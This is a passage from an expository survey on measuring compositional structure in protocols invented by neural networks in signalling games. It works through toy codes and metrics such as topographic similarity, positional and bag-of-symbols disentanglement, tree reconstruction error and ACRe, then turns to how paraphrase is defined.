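Westerståhl thinks the mathematics makes a simple trick look deep. One can get the same result by pairing each expression with its old meaning and treating the pair as the expression's new meaning. No two expressions then mean the same, so the language always passes the substitution test. An invented protocol without synonyms therefore passes the test automatically, even if its code is random.

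### What has to stay fixed

Westerståhl replies that the principle has content if the structure of expressions and the meanings of both parts and wholes are settled independently. The proofs all adjust one of these afterwards. For English, speakers' judgements provide independent evidence. Speakers can judge that two words are synonyms and that two sentences containing them differ in meaning. Zadrozny's construction avoids this conflict by giving the two words different meanings, despite the speakers' judgement that they are synonyms.

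Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that no compositional assignment could avoid this. If two words are not interchangeable everywhere, a compositional theory has to give them different meanings. Anyone who insists that the words still mean the same has added a constraint to the principle. Westerståhl's practical advice still holds, because both sides agree that a linguist learns little from the bare formula. Janssen, in *Compositionality*, treats the principle as a methodological guide for building theories, and no observation can confirm or refute it.

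We have less independent evidence about what symbols mean in an invented protocol than in English. The inputs fix the meanings of whole messages, but researchers can't ask the networks what a symbol means, so they have to make further choices to assign meanings to symbols.

One choice is what counts as a part. The principle of compositionality leaves this open even for English, where "a lot of" could be three units or one, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Human languages build words out of meaningless sounds, but a 2023 study by Ueda, Ishii and colleagues, cited by Bailey and colleagues, found that invented languages do not by default build their units of meaning out of meaningless symbols. That supports treating single symbols as parts. But *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* found many units made of several symbols, so the choice needs checking for each protocol.

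Another choice is which operations can combine the parts. Zadrozny himself recommends restricting them, and illustrates this with written numerals. If a grammar builds numerals by adding digits at the end, the value of the new numeral is always ten times the old value plus the new digit: 342 is 10 × 34 + 2. If the grammar adds digits at the front instead, a 3 contributes 30 in front of 7 and 300 in front of 42, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer for every numeral. This second grammar also fails the substitution test, because 7 and 07 have the same value but adding a 3 in front turns them into 37 and 307.

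Korbak and colleagues ran into the same problem with nine codes they wrote for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. The codes included a random one and a holistic one, whose messages have meaning only as wholes. For each code they trained a compositional approximation, which represents every colour and shape as a vector and combines the vectors to reproduce the messages. When the combining operation was addition or a simple linear transformation, the random and holistic codes fitted poorly, as they should. When it was a small neural network with 50 hidden units, even these codes fitted well, because a flexible enough operation can memorise every combination, as Zadrozny's tables do.

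A memorised table, however, gives no meanings for combinations that are not in it. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, in an example that Russin and colleagues retell. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker could know the 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, or could have memorised all 100 sentences, and would behave identically on those sentences either way. So Evans proposed teaching the speaker a sentence with a new name. A speaker who knows the rule can then understand the new name with the other nine predicates, while one who has memorised sentences cannot. Testing agents on held-out combinations in emergent communication uses a similar idea.

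### Compositional with respect to which features?

Even a held-out test depends on a choice of attributes. An object is "matched" if it is a red circle or a blue square, and "unmatched" otherwise. Suppose a learner of the entangled code describes objects by whether they are matched and by their shape. After seeing *ac* for a matched circle, *bd* for an unmatched square and *bc* for an unmatched circle, the learner concludes that *a* means matched, *b* unmatched, *c* circle and *d* square, and correctly predicts *ad* for the blue square.

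The same learner makes a mistake on the regular code. It has seen *ac* for a matched circle, *ad* for an unmatched square and *bc* for an unmatched circle. For the matched square, it combines the *a* from *ac* with the *d* from *ad* and gets *ad*, which already means red square. Each code is regular for one learner and entangled for the other, although the objects and messages are the same for both.

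Bailey and colleagues quote a conclusion from Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) that a definition of compositionality has to name the features with respect to which it holds. A sender that works from photographs may rely on features that people cannot perceive. It might combine these regularly even though an experimenter looking for colours and objects finds no structure.

Some indirect evidence of this comes from a 2018 experiment, described by Bailey and colleagues, that used pictures people had annotated with attributes. Networks given the annotations developed codes that scored higher on a common measure of compositionality than the codes of networks given the pictures. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the pictures may support other valid systems of concepts that do not match the annotations. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that it is harder for networks to extract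 any clean set of attributes from pixels. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding the features that the sender actually uses.

Whether a protocol counts as compositional depends on the chosen features, but that doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. An experimenter who wants people to understand a protocol has good reason to care about colour and shape. But a low score under those features shows only that the protocol lacks structure people would recognise.

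### When one part modifies another

In all the examples so far, a message stands for the overlap of what its parts stand for. A "blue circle" is anything that is both blue and a circle. Korbak and colleagues call this trivial compositionality, a term they take from a 2020 paper by Shane Steinert-Threlkeld. In non-trivial composition, the meaning of the whole is a more complicated function of the parts.

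The word "good" picks out different people depending on the noun it modifies. If it stood for a fixed set of good people, a good cook would be anyone in both that set and the set of cooks, so a good cook who also climbs would be a good climber. The meaning of "good" is more like an instruction for selecting members of the group the noun names.

Negation is even simpler. Korbak and colleagues designed a code for two shapes, box and circle, with only one shape word, *x*, for boxes. To say "circle", the sender writes *!x*, "not a box". The *!* is an operation that turns the set of boxes into the set of everything else, and doesn't stand for a set of objects itself. In another of their codes, the message depends on context, so the sender leaves out the shape if the receiver only needs to know the colour.

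Korbak and colleagues apply the non-trivial label broadly. It also covers a code in which *d* means blue in first position and square in second, though this code is as trivial as the regular one if "*d* in first position" and "*d* in second position" are treated as two symbols. They also classify entangled codes as non-trivially compositional. In one of these, each colour and shape has a number, and each of the two symbols depends on the sum or the difference of the two numbers. The entangled toy code is similar but smaller. With red and circle as 0 and blue and square as 1, its first symbol is *a* when the sum is even and *b* when it is odd.

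Bailey and colleagues call this definition unconventional because it admits languages in which words make sense only as part of a complete message. The disagreement affects how to interpret low scores. Korbak and colleagues' non-trivial codes scored low on most of the measures they tested. For negation, the low scores clearly reflect a fault in the measures, since every human language has something like negation. For the entangled codes, the low scores are arguably right, because these codes have no words for colours.

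Havrylov and Titov's prefix code falls in between. Its second symbol narrows the category that the first one selected, much as "good" narrows "cook". But "good" narrows "cook" and "climber" in a similar way, by selecting those who cook or climb well. If the second symbol divides animals and food in unrelated ways, its meaning is only a table of cases, like Zadrozny's entry for "high".

Most signalling games put little pressure on the networks to go beyond trivial composition, in which the meanings of a message's parts simply overlap. If every input is a list of attribute values, a message that names each value describes the input completely. Finding only trivial composition in such a game is therefore weak evidence about whether networks could invent negation or words like "biggest".

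### Generalisation, productivity, regularity and disentanglement

Compositionality is a property of a code, whereas systematic generalisation, which is success on new combinations of familiar values, also depends on what the networks have learned. Researchers often treat the two as the same, and according to LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, machine learning usually reduces compositionality to something like systematic generalisation. A receiver may fail on new messages in a perfectly regular code because it memorised the old ones. It may also succeed without using the parts separately, for instance by relying on the similarity between a new message and whole messages it already knows.

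Freeborn describes a receiver that handles a compositional code without understanding its parts. One sender signals whether a professor is wearing a dress or a suit, and another signals whether the garment is red or blue. The receiver keeps an urn for each pair of signals and learns all four pairs perfectly. Then the second sender replaces "red" with a new signal, as if switching to the French "rouge". A receiver that understood the parts would still know whether the garment was a dress or a suit. This receiver has no urn for "dress" alone, so it gets no information from messages with the new signal. It loses about one bit of information per message on average, twice as much as a receiver that understood the parts.

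Freeborn fixes this by giving the receiver an urn for each single signal and adding up the evidence. But "red" also supports a red suit and "dress" also supports a blue dress, so with addition alone the receiver would choose the red dress only half the time. Freeborn adds a function that makes the receiver favor the best-supported act more strongly. The result is in effect a very simple neural network, which suggests that neural receivers can learn to use the parts of a message, though a given receiver may not.

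Productivity is the ability to understand or produce a very large number of new expressions with limited means. A compositional code can lack it, as the regular toy code does, because it has only four messages and a learner who knows them all has nothing new to say. A productive system can also fail to be compositional. Someone who reads numerals built from the front can work out the value of any numeral, however long, by counting its digits, but the number of digits is a fact about the expression and not part of its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to the usual argument from productivity, which is that speakers might compute the meaning of a new sentence from the words themselves as well as from their meanings.

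Regularity is stricter than compositionality because it requires each value to have one symbol in one place. The synonym and free-order codes are compositional but irregular. Homonymy is harder to handle because Montague's formula assigns each expression a single meaning. Many linguists treat "bank" as two words that sound the same. Lappin and Zadrozny prefer theories that give an expression a set of possible interpretations, determined systematically by its parts. Under that approach, a protocol in which one symbol stands for both red and blue can be systematic, even though the receiver can't always identify the input.

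Disentanglement originally described the vectors inside or between networks. A representation is disentangled if each of its elements tracks one underlying attribute. A sender can receive a disentangled input and still produce an entangled message, because its layers can mix colour and shape in any way that helps the receiver. Researchers also apply the term to messages, where it means nearly the same as regularity. The synonym code is not disentangled by that standard, because its symbol *e* occurs only with red squares. A receiver who hears *e* learns the shape as well as the colour, although *e* means only "red".

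## How compositional structure is measured

Under Montague's formula, a protocol is either compositional or not, but researchers who study invented protocols want to compare degrees of structure, as Chaabouni and colleagues point out. Researchers have therefore devised scores, most of which compare the messages with a list of attributes that the experimenter supplies.

Bailey and colleagues reviewed 35 studies that assessed compositionality, most of which used more than one method. Topographic similarity was used in 26 studies, and a test on new inputs was also used in 26. Twenty relied at least partly on inspecting the messages, as Havrylov and Titov did, and twelve used other methods.

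The four toy codes for red and blue circles and squares show how three common measures behave. All three have a maximum of 1.

| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ac | ad | bc | bd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synonym | ac | ed | bc | bd | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Free-order | ac | ad | bc | db | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
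| Entangled | ac | bd | bc | ad | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity, or topsim, is high when similar meanings have similar messages. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed it in 2006 for simulations of language evolution, and Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, applied it to neural networks. The formula is

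topsim = ρ(distance between meanings, distance between messages)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of inputs. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of inputs, count the attributes on which they differ.
2. For the same pair, find the edit distance between the messages, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.
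3. Rank the pairs by each distance, give tied pairs their average rank, and correlate the two sets of ranks.

Four toy objects make six pairs:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Regular | Synonym | Free-order | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
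| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Because every distance is 1 or 2, the correlation depends only on how often the 2s coincide. Let M be the share of pairs whose meanings are at distance 2, S the share whose messages are, and B the share for which both are true. Then

ρ = (B − M·S) / √(M(1 − M)·S(1 − S))

In the synonym code, M is 1/3, S is 1/2 and B is 1/3, which gives a score of 0.167/0.236 = 0.71. The only misplaced pair is the red circle and the red square, whose messages *ac* and *ed* have nothing in common. In the free-order code, S is 2/3 and the score is 0.50. The message *db* uses the same *d* as *ad* and the same *b* as *bc*, but in different positions. In the entangled code, the two pairs of objects with nothing in common have similar messages, so B is 0 and the score is negative.

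Homonymy also lowers topsim, because using one symbol for two meanings makes messages about different things more similar. Negation lowers it too, because one extra word can reverse a meaning. Bailey and colleagues cite estimates that between 9% and 32% of English sentences contain a negation.

A high topsim score is more informative than a low one. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), languages with high scores are likely to be compositional and a random mapping scores near 0, but synonymy and free word order can lower a compositional language's score. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which studies codes that people and language models develop, therefore reports separate measures of variation alongside topsim.

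Low scores are common. Lazaridou and colleagues gave their networks 363 concepts, such as "cat" and "sofa", as lists of attributes. With messages of up to 2, 5 and 10 symbols, the topsim scores were 0.13, 0.16 and 0.26 respectively. With two symbols, the sender used only 31 different messages, so each stood for about a dozen concepts on average. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* found no obvious correlation between topsim and the number of attributes that a typical morpheme expresses, although languages whose morphemes each express one attribute should score highest if topsim tracked composition closely.

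### Measures based on positions and symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high when each position in the message tells the receiver about one attribute only:

posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

Here L is the message length, s_j is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes about which s_j gives the most and second most information. Dividing by the entropy H(s_j) means that a position scores 1 only if a₁ accounts for all the variation in its symbol.

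In the regular code, the first symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is one bit, so the position scores 1. The same holds for the second position, with colour and shape swapped.

In the synonym code, the first symbol is *a* a quarter of the time, *e* a quarter of the time and *b* half the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. It carries one bit about colour, but because *a* occurs only with circles and *e* only with squares, it also carries half a bit about shape. The position therefore scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 1/3, and its average with the second position, which scores 1, is 0.67. In the free-order code, both positions carry information about both attributes, and the average is 0.33. In the entangled code, the first symbol carries no information about either attribute and scores 0, while the second identifies the shape perfectly and scores 1, so the average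 is 0.50.

Posdis therefore ranks the entangled code above the free-order one, although the free-order code has a word for every colour and the entangled code has none.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores position. It replaces s_j with n_v, the number of times that symbol v occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary V:

bosdis = (1/|V|) Σ_v [I(n_v; a₁) − I(n_v; a₂)] / H(n_v)

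The free-order code scores 1.00 because *a* always accompanies red, *b* blue, *c* circles and *d* squares. In the synonym code, *b*, *c* and *d* score 1, but *a* scores 0 because it occurs only in the message for the red circle, which makes it equally informative about colour and shape. The symbol *e* also scores 0, so the average over the five symbols is 3/5 = 0.60. In the entangled code, *c* and *d* score 1, and *a* and *b* score 0.

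Chaabouni and colleagues compared topsim, posdis and bosdis on hand-made languages with two attributes, four values each and three-symbol messages. One language used its first two symbols together to encode the first attribute and its third symbol to encode the second. It scored 1 on posdis but 0.82 on topsim, because changing the first attribute could change either one symbol or two. Two other languages both scored 0.75 on topsim, but one scored 0.79 on posdis and 0.13 on bosdis, while the other scored 0.43 on posdis and 1 on bosdis.

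The measures also agree only weakly on protocols that networks invented. Across all successful runs, the correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and 0.38 between topsim and bosdis. Both topsim and bosdis fell as Chaabouni and colleagues allowed more possible messages. They regard this as a flaw, since a good measure should describe a language's structure whatever channel it uses. The scores may fall because a larger channel leaves more room for synonyms.

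### Context independence and residual entropy

*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) introduced context independence, which is high when each value has its own symbol:

context independence = (1/n) Σ_c p(s_c|c) · p(c|s_c)

The sum runs over the n values c, such as red or square, and s_c is the symbol most closely associated with c. The first probability is how often the symbol appears when the value is present, and the second is how often the value is present when the symbol appears. Synonyms lower the first probability, and homonyms lower the second.

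The regular and free-order codes score 1. In the synonym code, *a* appears in only half of the messages about red things, so red contributes 0.5 and the average is 0.875. In the entangled code, red and blue contribute 0.25 each, and the average is 0.625. This ranking matches our intuitions better than the posdis ranking does. One protocol in the 2018 experiments scored 0.74, and its developers describe it as relatively context-independent.

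Residual entropy, from Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, runs the other way, from 0 for compositional to 1 for not. The experimenter assigns each position in the message to one of the N attributes and measures how uncertain each attribute remains once its positions are known:

residual entropy = min_p (1/N) Σ_i H(A_i | m[p_i]) / H(A_i)

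A_i is the i-th attribute, p_i is the set of positions assigned to it, and m[p_i] denotes the symbols in those positions. The minimum is over all assignments.

Synonyms do not raise the score on this measure. In the synonym code, both *a* and *e* identify red, so no uncertainty about colour remains and the score is 0. The entangled code scores 0.5, because no assignment of positions to attributes removes the uncertainty about both. The free-order code also scores 0, but only because it is so small that no symbol happens to be ambiguous within its position. This would not hold if many messages were reversed.

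Resnick and colleagues used binary messages to describe inputs with six attributes of ten values each. An arbitrary code for the million possible inputs needs 20 bits, while a code that gives each attribute its own bits needs four bits per attribute, or 24 in total. As expected, perfect residual entropy appeared only in channels of at least 24 bits. The measure also detected a 24-bit network that had memorised its training inputs, with 100% accuracy on them and 0% on new combinations.

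With six attributes and 24 positions, there are 6²⁴ possible assignments to search, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. A shortcut that Bailey and colleagues attribute to a 2021 paper by Perkins assigns each position to the attribute it gives the most information about, which takes only 144 comparisons. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) uses a simpler, related measure for binary codes. This measure finds the signal bit that best predicts each meaning bit, averages the remaining uncertainty, and subtracts the result from 1.

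### The same measures on larger codes

Four objects are too few to show how much variation can cost. Suppose instead that there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, and that every message has two symbols. The first five codes below are all compositional, with a fixed meaning for each symbol or for each symbol in each position:

- The regular code has one symbol for each value, with colour first.
- Two others are the same except that each value has two or four synonyms, and the sender picks one at random.
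- The random-order code has one symbol for each value, but the sender tosses a coin to decide which comes first.
- The order-sensitive code uses the same 100 symbols for both attributes, so that a symbol means one thing in first position and another in second, like the two words in "orange orange".

In the entangled code, the second symbol identifies the shape. To get the first symbol, the sender numbers the colours from 0 to 99 and the shapes from 0 to 99, adds the colour's number to the shape's number, and subtracts 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

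| Code | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis | Context independence | Residual entropy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two synonyms | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four synonyms | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random order | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Order-sensitive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Entangled | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

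If each colour has k synonyms, two inputs with the same colour get the same colour symbol only one time in k, so topsim is close to 1/√k. With four synonyms, topsim is about 0.5, almost exactly the entangled code's score.

A fully compositional code can score low on any one of these measures. Posdis is 0 for random order, because each position is as likely to name a shape as a colour. Bosdis is 0 for the order-sensitive code, because the number of times a symbol occurs is equally informative about both attributes. Context independence is lower for the code with four synonyms than for the entangled code, and residual entropy doesn't distinguish random order from entanglement. Reporting several measures helps, because each kind of variation produces a different pattern of scores across the columns.

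### Tree reconstruction error

The measures so far look for traces of composition. Tree reconstruction error, or TRE, tests Montague's formula more directly. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed to build the best compositional imitation of a protocol and measure how far it falls short:

1. Choose a distance δ between messages and an operation ∗ that combines two representations.
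2. Give each basic concept, such as red or circle, an adjustable representation.
3. Build the imitation f̂ for each complex input with the operation, so that f̂(red circle) = f̂(red) ∗ f̂(circle).
4. Adjust the representations until the imitation is as close as possible to the sender's real messages f(x).

The score is the error that remains, averaged over the n inputs:

TRE = (1/n) Σ_x δ(f(x), f̂(x))

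For the toy codes, let the operation be writing one symbol after another, and let the distance be the number of wrong symbols. The regular code has an error of 0. The best dictionary for the synonym code lists *a* for red and gets one symbol wrong in four messages, for an error of 0.25. The free-order and entangled codes both have an error of 0.5, so this strict form of TRE does not distinguish them.

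Andreas proves that TRE is zero exactly when the formula holds. The triviality objection applies here too, so the experimenter must restrict the composition operation in advance.

He also tested the method on English by comparing the vectors that a standard language-processing method gives two-word phrases with the sums of their words' vectors. People tended to rate phrases with larger errors as less compositional, although the correlation was modest, at −0.34. "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the smallest errors, and "nest egg" and "lip service" some of the largest.

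A degenerate protocol can also get a perfect score. If the sender always produces the same message, a dictionary can reproduce it without error. In a game with 100 pairs of networks, Andreas found that low TRE accompanied poor communication more often than good communication, largely because of strategies like this. TRE can therefore be interpreted only alongside the success rate.

Andreas also links TRE to topsim. If TRE is low for every input, and the distance between messages meets reasonable conditions, then two messages can't be much further apart than their meanings. The converse fails because different meanings may have the same representation. For instance, a system that represents sums by their results represents both 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 as 5.

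### A test on constructed codes

Korbak and colleagues used their nine hand-written codes to check seven measures. These are examples of the messages:

| Code | Blue square | Blue circle | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | hf | hi | One symbol for each colour and each shape |
| Order-sensitive | dd | da | *d* means blue in first position and square in second |
| Negation | ax | a!x | *x* is "box" and *!x* is "not a box" |
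| Context-sensitive | ec, e or c | eh, e or h | The sender leaves out what the receiver doesn't need |
| Entangled | ii | jd | The symbols give the difference and sum of two numbers |
| Rotated | di | ef | Similar to entangled, without wrapping around |
| Diagonal | dd | jj | The first symbol gives the sum, the second a place among objects with that sum |
| Holistic | ia | hj | An arbitrary message for each object, never repeated |
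| Random | fj | eg | Arbitrary, with repeats |

They computed topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence, TRE and conflict count, and tested a newly trained receiver on the 20% of objects it had not seen. Conflict count is the number of exceptions to the main meaning of each symbol in each position. It requires as many symbols as attributes, so it is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes.

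Almost all the measures scored the trivially compositional code high and the holistic and random codes low, but only TRE also scored all six non-trivial codes high. Topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count detected at most the simplest of these six, such as negation and order-sensitivity. The receiver's accuracy on new objects was low for all six except the order-sensitive code. Korbak and colleagues suggest that this receiver may have been too weak to learn the other five, in which case the codes were not at fault.

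Korbak and colleagues conjecture that the other measures fail because their designers took trivial composition as the standard case. TRE does not prescribe how the parts of a message should combine, so they chose a linear operation, which multiplies the vector for each concept by a matrix and adds the results. They fitted the matrices to each code.

With a linear operation, TRE can reproduce a code that has no separate words for colour and shape. Suppose that colour number i and shape number j are encoded together as symbol number i + j. If each symbol k gets the score (2ki − k²) + 2kj, the highest-scoring symbol is always k = i + j, because the score differs from −(k − i − j)² only by an amount that is the same for every k. A linear operation can produce this score because it is the sum of one term that depends on colour and one that depends on shape.

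The trick fails when the sums wrap around, as in the toy entangled code, where 1 + 1 gives 0. Korbak and colleagues' printed examples avoid this because ten symbols are enough for five colours and five shapes. Whether TRE rates an entangled code as compositional therefore depends on the code's arithmetic and the operation the experimenter allows.

TRE also requires more advance information than the other measures, because the experimenter must know the order in which to combine the concepts in each input as well as the concepts themselves. In Bailey and colleagues' example of a red ball on a brown table, the structure has to be (((red, ball), on), (brown, table)), because a different order might describe a table on a ball. This information may not be available for photographs. Bailey and colleagues also note that Korbak and colleagues measured how well a compositional rule can generate the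 messages, which leaves open whether the receiver interprets them compositionally.

### Approximate compositional reconstruction

TRE has to construct representations for concepts like "red", because the target in an ordinary referential game always has a shape too, so no message means just "red". *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) changes the game so that such messages exist. The sender sees ten pictures that fit a concept and ten that don't, and the receiver has to sort pictures by the same concept. The 312 concepts are either simple, such as "red", or combinations, such as "blue or rectangle" and "not yellow and circle".

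Their method, approximate compositional reconstruction (ACRe), looks for operations that turn real messages into other real messages. They first train a small language model for each basic concept to imitate the sender's messages for it. Then they freeze those models and train another network for each of the operations AND, OR and NOT. The AND network, for example, receives a message for "red" and one for "triangle" and learns to produce the sender's message for "red and triangle". In symbols,

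p̂(m|c) = p̂_c(m) if c is a basic concept

p̂(m|c) = E[p̂_ω(m | m₁, m₂)] if c = ω(c₁, c₂)

where ω is an operation such as AND, and the average E runs over messages m₁ and m₂ that the models produce for c₁ and c₂.

These networks are flexible enough to memorise combinations, so Mu and Goodman held out 20% of the AND and OR concepts. They gave the receiver ACRe's messages for the held-out concepts and recorded its accuracy. For comparison, they gave it the sender's own messages, the sender's messages for the most similar concept, and random messages. In one version of the game the sender and receiver saw the same pictures, and in the other they saw different pictures of the same concept.

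| Messages for held-out concepts | Accuracy, same pictures | Accuracy, different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own | 86% | 84% |
| ACRe | 65% | 70% |
| Most similar concept | 56% | 56% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |

The protocols had some structure that ACRe could extend to new combinations, but much less than it needed to replace the sender. Mu and Goodman can't tell whether the shortfall comes from a lack of composition in the protocols or from ACRe's failure to find the right rule.

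ACRe is unusually tolerant of paraphrase because it judges messages by what the receiver does with them. A reconstruction worded differently from the sender's message still counts as a success if the receiver understands it. The language models also learn a distribution of messages for each concept, so in principle they can handle several wordings for "red". Mu and Goodman also scored overlap with the sender's actual wording, a measure that does penalise paraphrase.

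ACRe can count an operation as composition even if people would not recognise it as such. One sender's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for both concepts, as a human phrase would, but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". ACRe approximated both messages better than the comparison methods. Like TRE, it requires the logical structure of every concept to be specified.

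### When the attributes are unknown

According to Bailey and colleagues, accuracy on new inputs and topsim are the only measures that researchers have managed to apply to inputs without a known list of attributes, such as natural photographs. This is one reason Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field converge on these two measures.

Experimenters can measure accuracy on new inputs without a list of the inputs' attributes, but it is a weaker test of compositional structure without one. They can hold out photographs, but can't ensure that each one is a new combination of familiar attribute values. The agents may succeed on a held-out photograph only because it resembles one from training.

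Topsim needs some measure of distance between meanings. Of the 26 studies that used it, 23 had attributes for this, because the inputs were lists of values, images generated from such lists, or images that people had annotated. The other three used the vectors that an image-recognition network produces, and treated photographs with similar vectors as similar in meaning. In two of these, topsim correlated poorly with performance on new inputs. Bailey and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The agents' representations may change during training, so that they no longer match the image-recognition network on which pictures are similar. Also, topsim reflects only the sender's behaviour, while success on new inputs depends on the receiver too.

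They recommend using the networks' internal representations for the distances, as one of the three studies did. A high score would then show that pictures the sender represents as similar get similar messages, but not that people would recognise the sender's features.

Other methods give an observer more detail but still need some description of the inputs. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, search for the best match between a protocol's words and natural-language concepts, which gives both an overall score and a translation table. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) bases its score on how short a description of a representation can be. In its tests on artificial data, the score fell as the lookup table or grammar behind the data became more complex, as it should.

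### Versions of topsim that tolerate variation

Bailey and colleagues want researchers to expand topsim into a family of measures that can detect composition despite synonymy, homonymy and free word order. At least 24 of the 26 studies that used topsim compared messages symbol by symbol, nearly always with edit distance. Bailey and colleagues know of no systematic study of the alternatives.

They suggest trying Jaccard similarity, which ignores order. Jaccard distance is 1 minus the fraction of the distinct symbols in two messages that appear in both. In the free-order toy code, *ad* and *db* share one symbol out of three, so their distance is 2/3. Every pair of objects that share one attribute is at this distance, and every pair that share none is at distance 1. Message distance therefore ranks the pairs exactly as meaning distance does, and topsim rises from 0.50 to 1.

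However, Jaccard distance can miss structure that depends on symbol order. Suppose a code has the messages *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, where the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. Its topsim is 1 with edit distance but 0 with Jaccard distance, which treats *ab* and *ba* as identical even though they stand for objects that differ in both colour and shape.

*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) adapts topsim for codes that express two attributes with one form, as the -s in "she walks" marks both person and number. It merges each pair of attributes in turn, recalculates topsim, and keeps the highest score. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of random codes, so a fair comparison would score them the same way.

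Synonyms are harder to handle. The synonym toy code still scores 0.71 under Jaccard distance, because *a* and *e* are different symbols. To define a distance that treats them as the same, the experimenter would have to know that both mean red, and so would have to work out part of the protocol's dictionary before measuring its structure.

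## Paraphrase and variation: definitions and measures

Synonymy is a relation between parts of messages, where one value has more than one symbol. Paraphrase is a relation between whole messages, where one content maps to more than one message. A protocol can have synonyms without paraphrases. The synonym toy code, for example, has two symbols for red, but its sender always uses *ac* for a red circle and *ed* for a red square. A protocol can also have paraphrases without synonyms, if the sender may put the same symbols in either order. Whether a protocol has paraphrases depends on what counts as the same content.

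### What counts as the same content

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a paraphrase, even in human languages. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, point out that logicians require exactly the same meaning, while linguists usually accept approximate sameness. By the looser standard, "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" are paraphrases, although only the second sounds like a complaint. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) still defines paraphrases by sameness of meaning. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, reviewed the tasks that researchers have called paraphrasing and found that some preserve meaning exactly while others only keep it similar.

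Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce paraphrases, and replacing a word with a synonym is only one of them. "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat" use the same main words in a different order. "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google" describe the same event from the buyer's and the seller's side. Bhagat and Hovy classified the changes in 355 pairs of matching phrases from two collections of English paraphrases. Synonyms accounted for 37% of the changes in one collection and 19% in the other, where another 32% relied on outside knowledge, such as replacing "the government" with "Bush". A measure that counted only synonyms would therefore miss most paraphrase in English.

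For an invented protocol, there are three possible standards.

The most lenient definition is *same input*, under which any two messages that the sender produces for one input are paraphrases. Researchers who study English often treat captions of the same picture as paraphrases. The COCO photographs that Havrylov and Titov used are a popular source of such captions. But Gohsen and colleagues give the example of a medieval picture whose captions on Wikipedia are "Twelfth century illustration of a man digging" and "An English serf at work digging, circa 1170". A reader learns that the man is English and a serf only from the second caption.

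Under another standard, *same action*, two messages are paraphrases if the receiver does the same thing with both. Which messages count as paraphrases then depends heavily on the task. If the candidates are a red circle and a blue square, "red" and "circle" lead to the same choice. If the receiver ignores messages, every message is a paraphrase of every other. Kharitonov and colleagues found a case like this in their number-guessing game. When the receiver already had the whole number, the sender's symbols still carried considerable information about it, but shuffling the symbols among rounds hardly affected the receiver's accuracy.

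Under the strictest standard, *same features*, two messages are paraphrases if they convey the same facts about the input. This standard is closest to the ordinary meaning of "paraphrase" and the hardest to test, because the experimenter has to find out what each message conveys.

### Similar messages and similar meanings

Ben Zion and colleagues point out that when a protocol allows paraphrase, inputs with similar messages should be similar, but inputs with dissimilar messages need not be different. Topsim does not account for this asymmetry because it compares every pair of inputs.

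Ben Zion and colleagues propose two properties that respect the asymmetry. A protocol is semantically consistent if inputs that share a message vary less than inputs in general:

average over messages m of Var[X | m] < Var[X]

A protocol is spatially meaningful if two inputs with similar messages are closer to each other, on average, than two inputs picked at random. Messages count as similar if they are identical or as close as two different messages can be.

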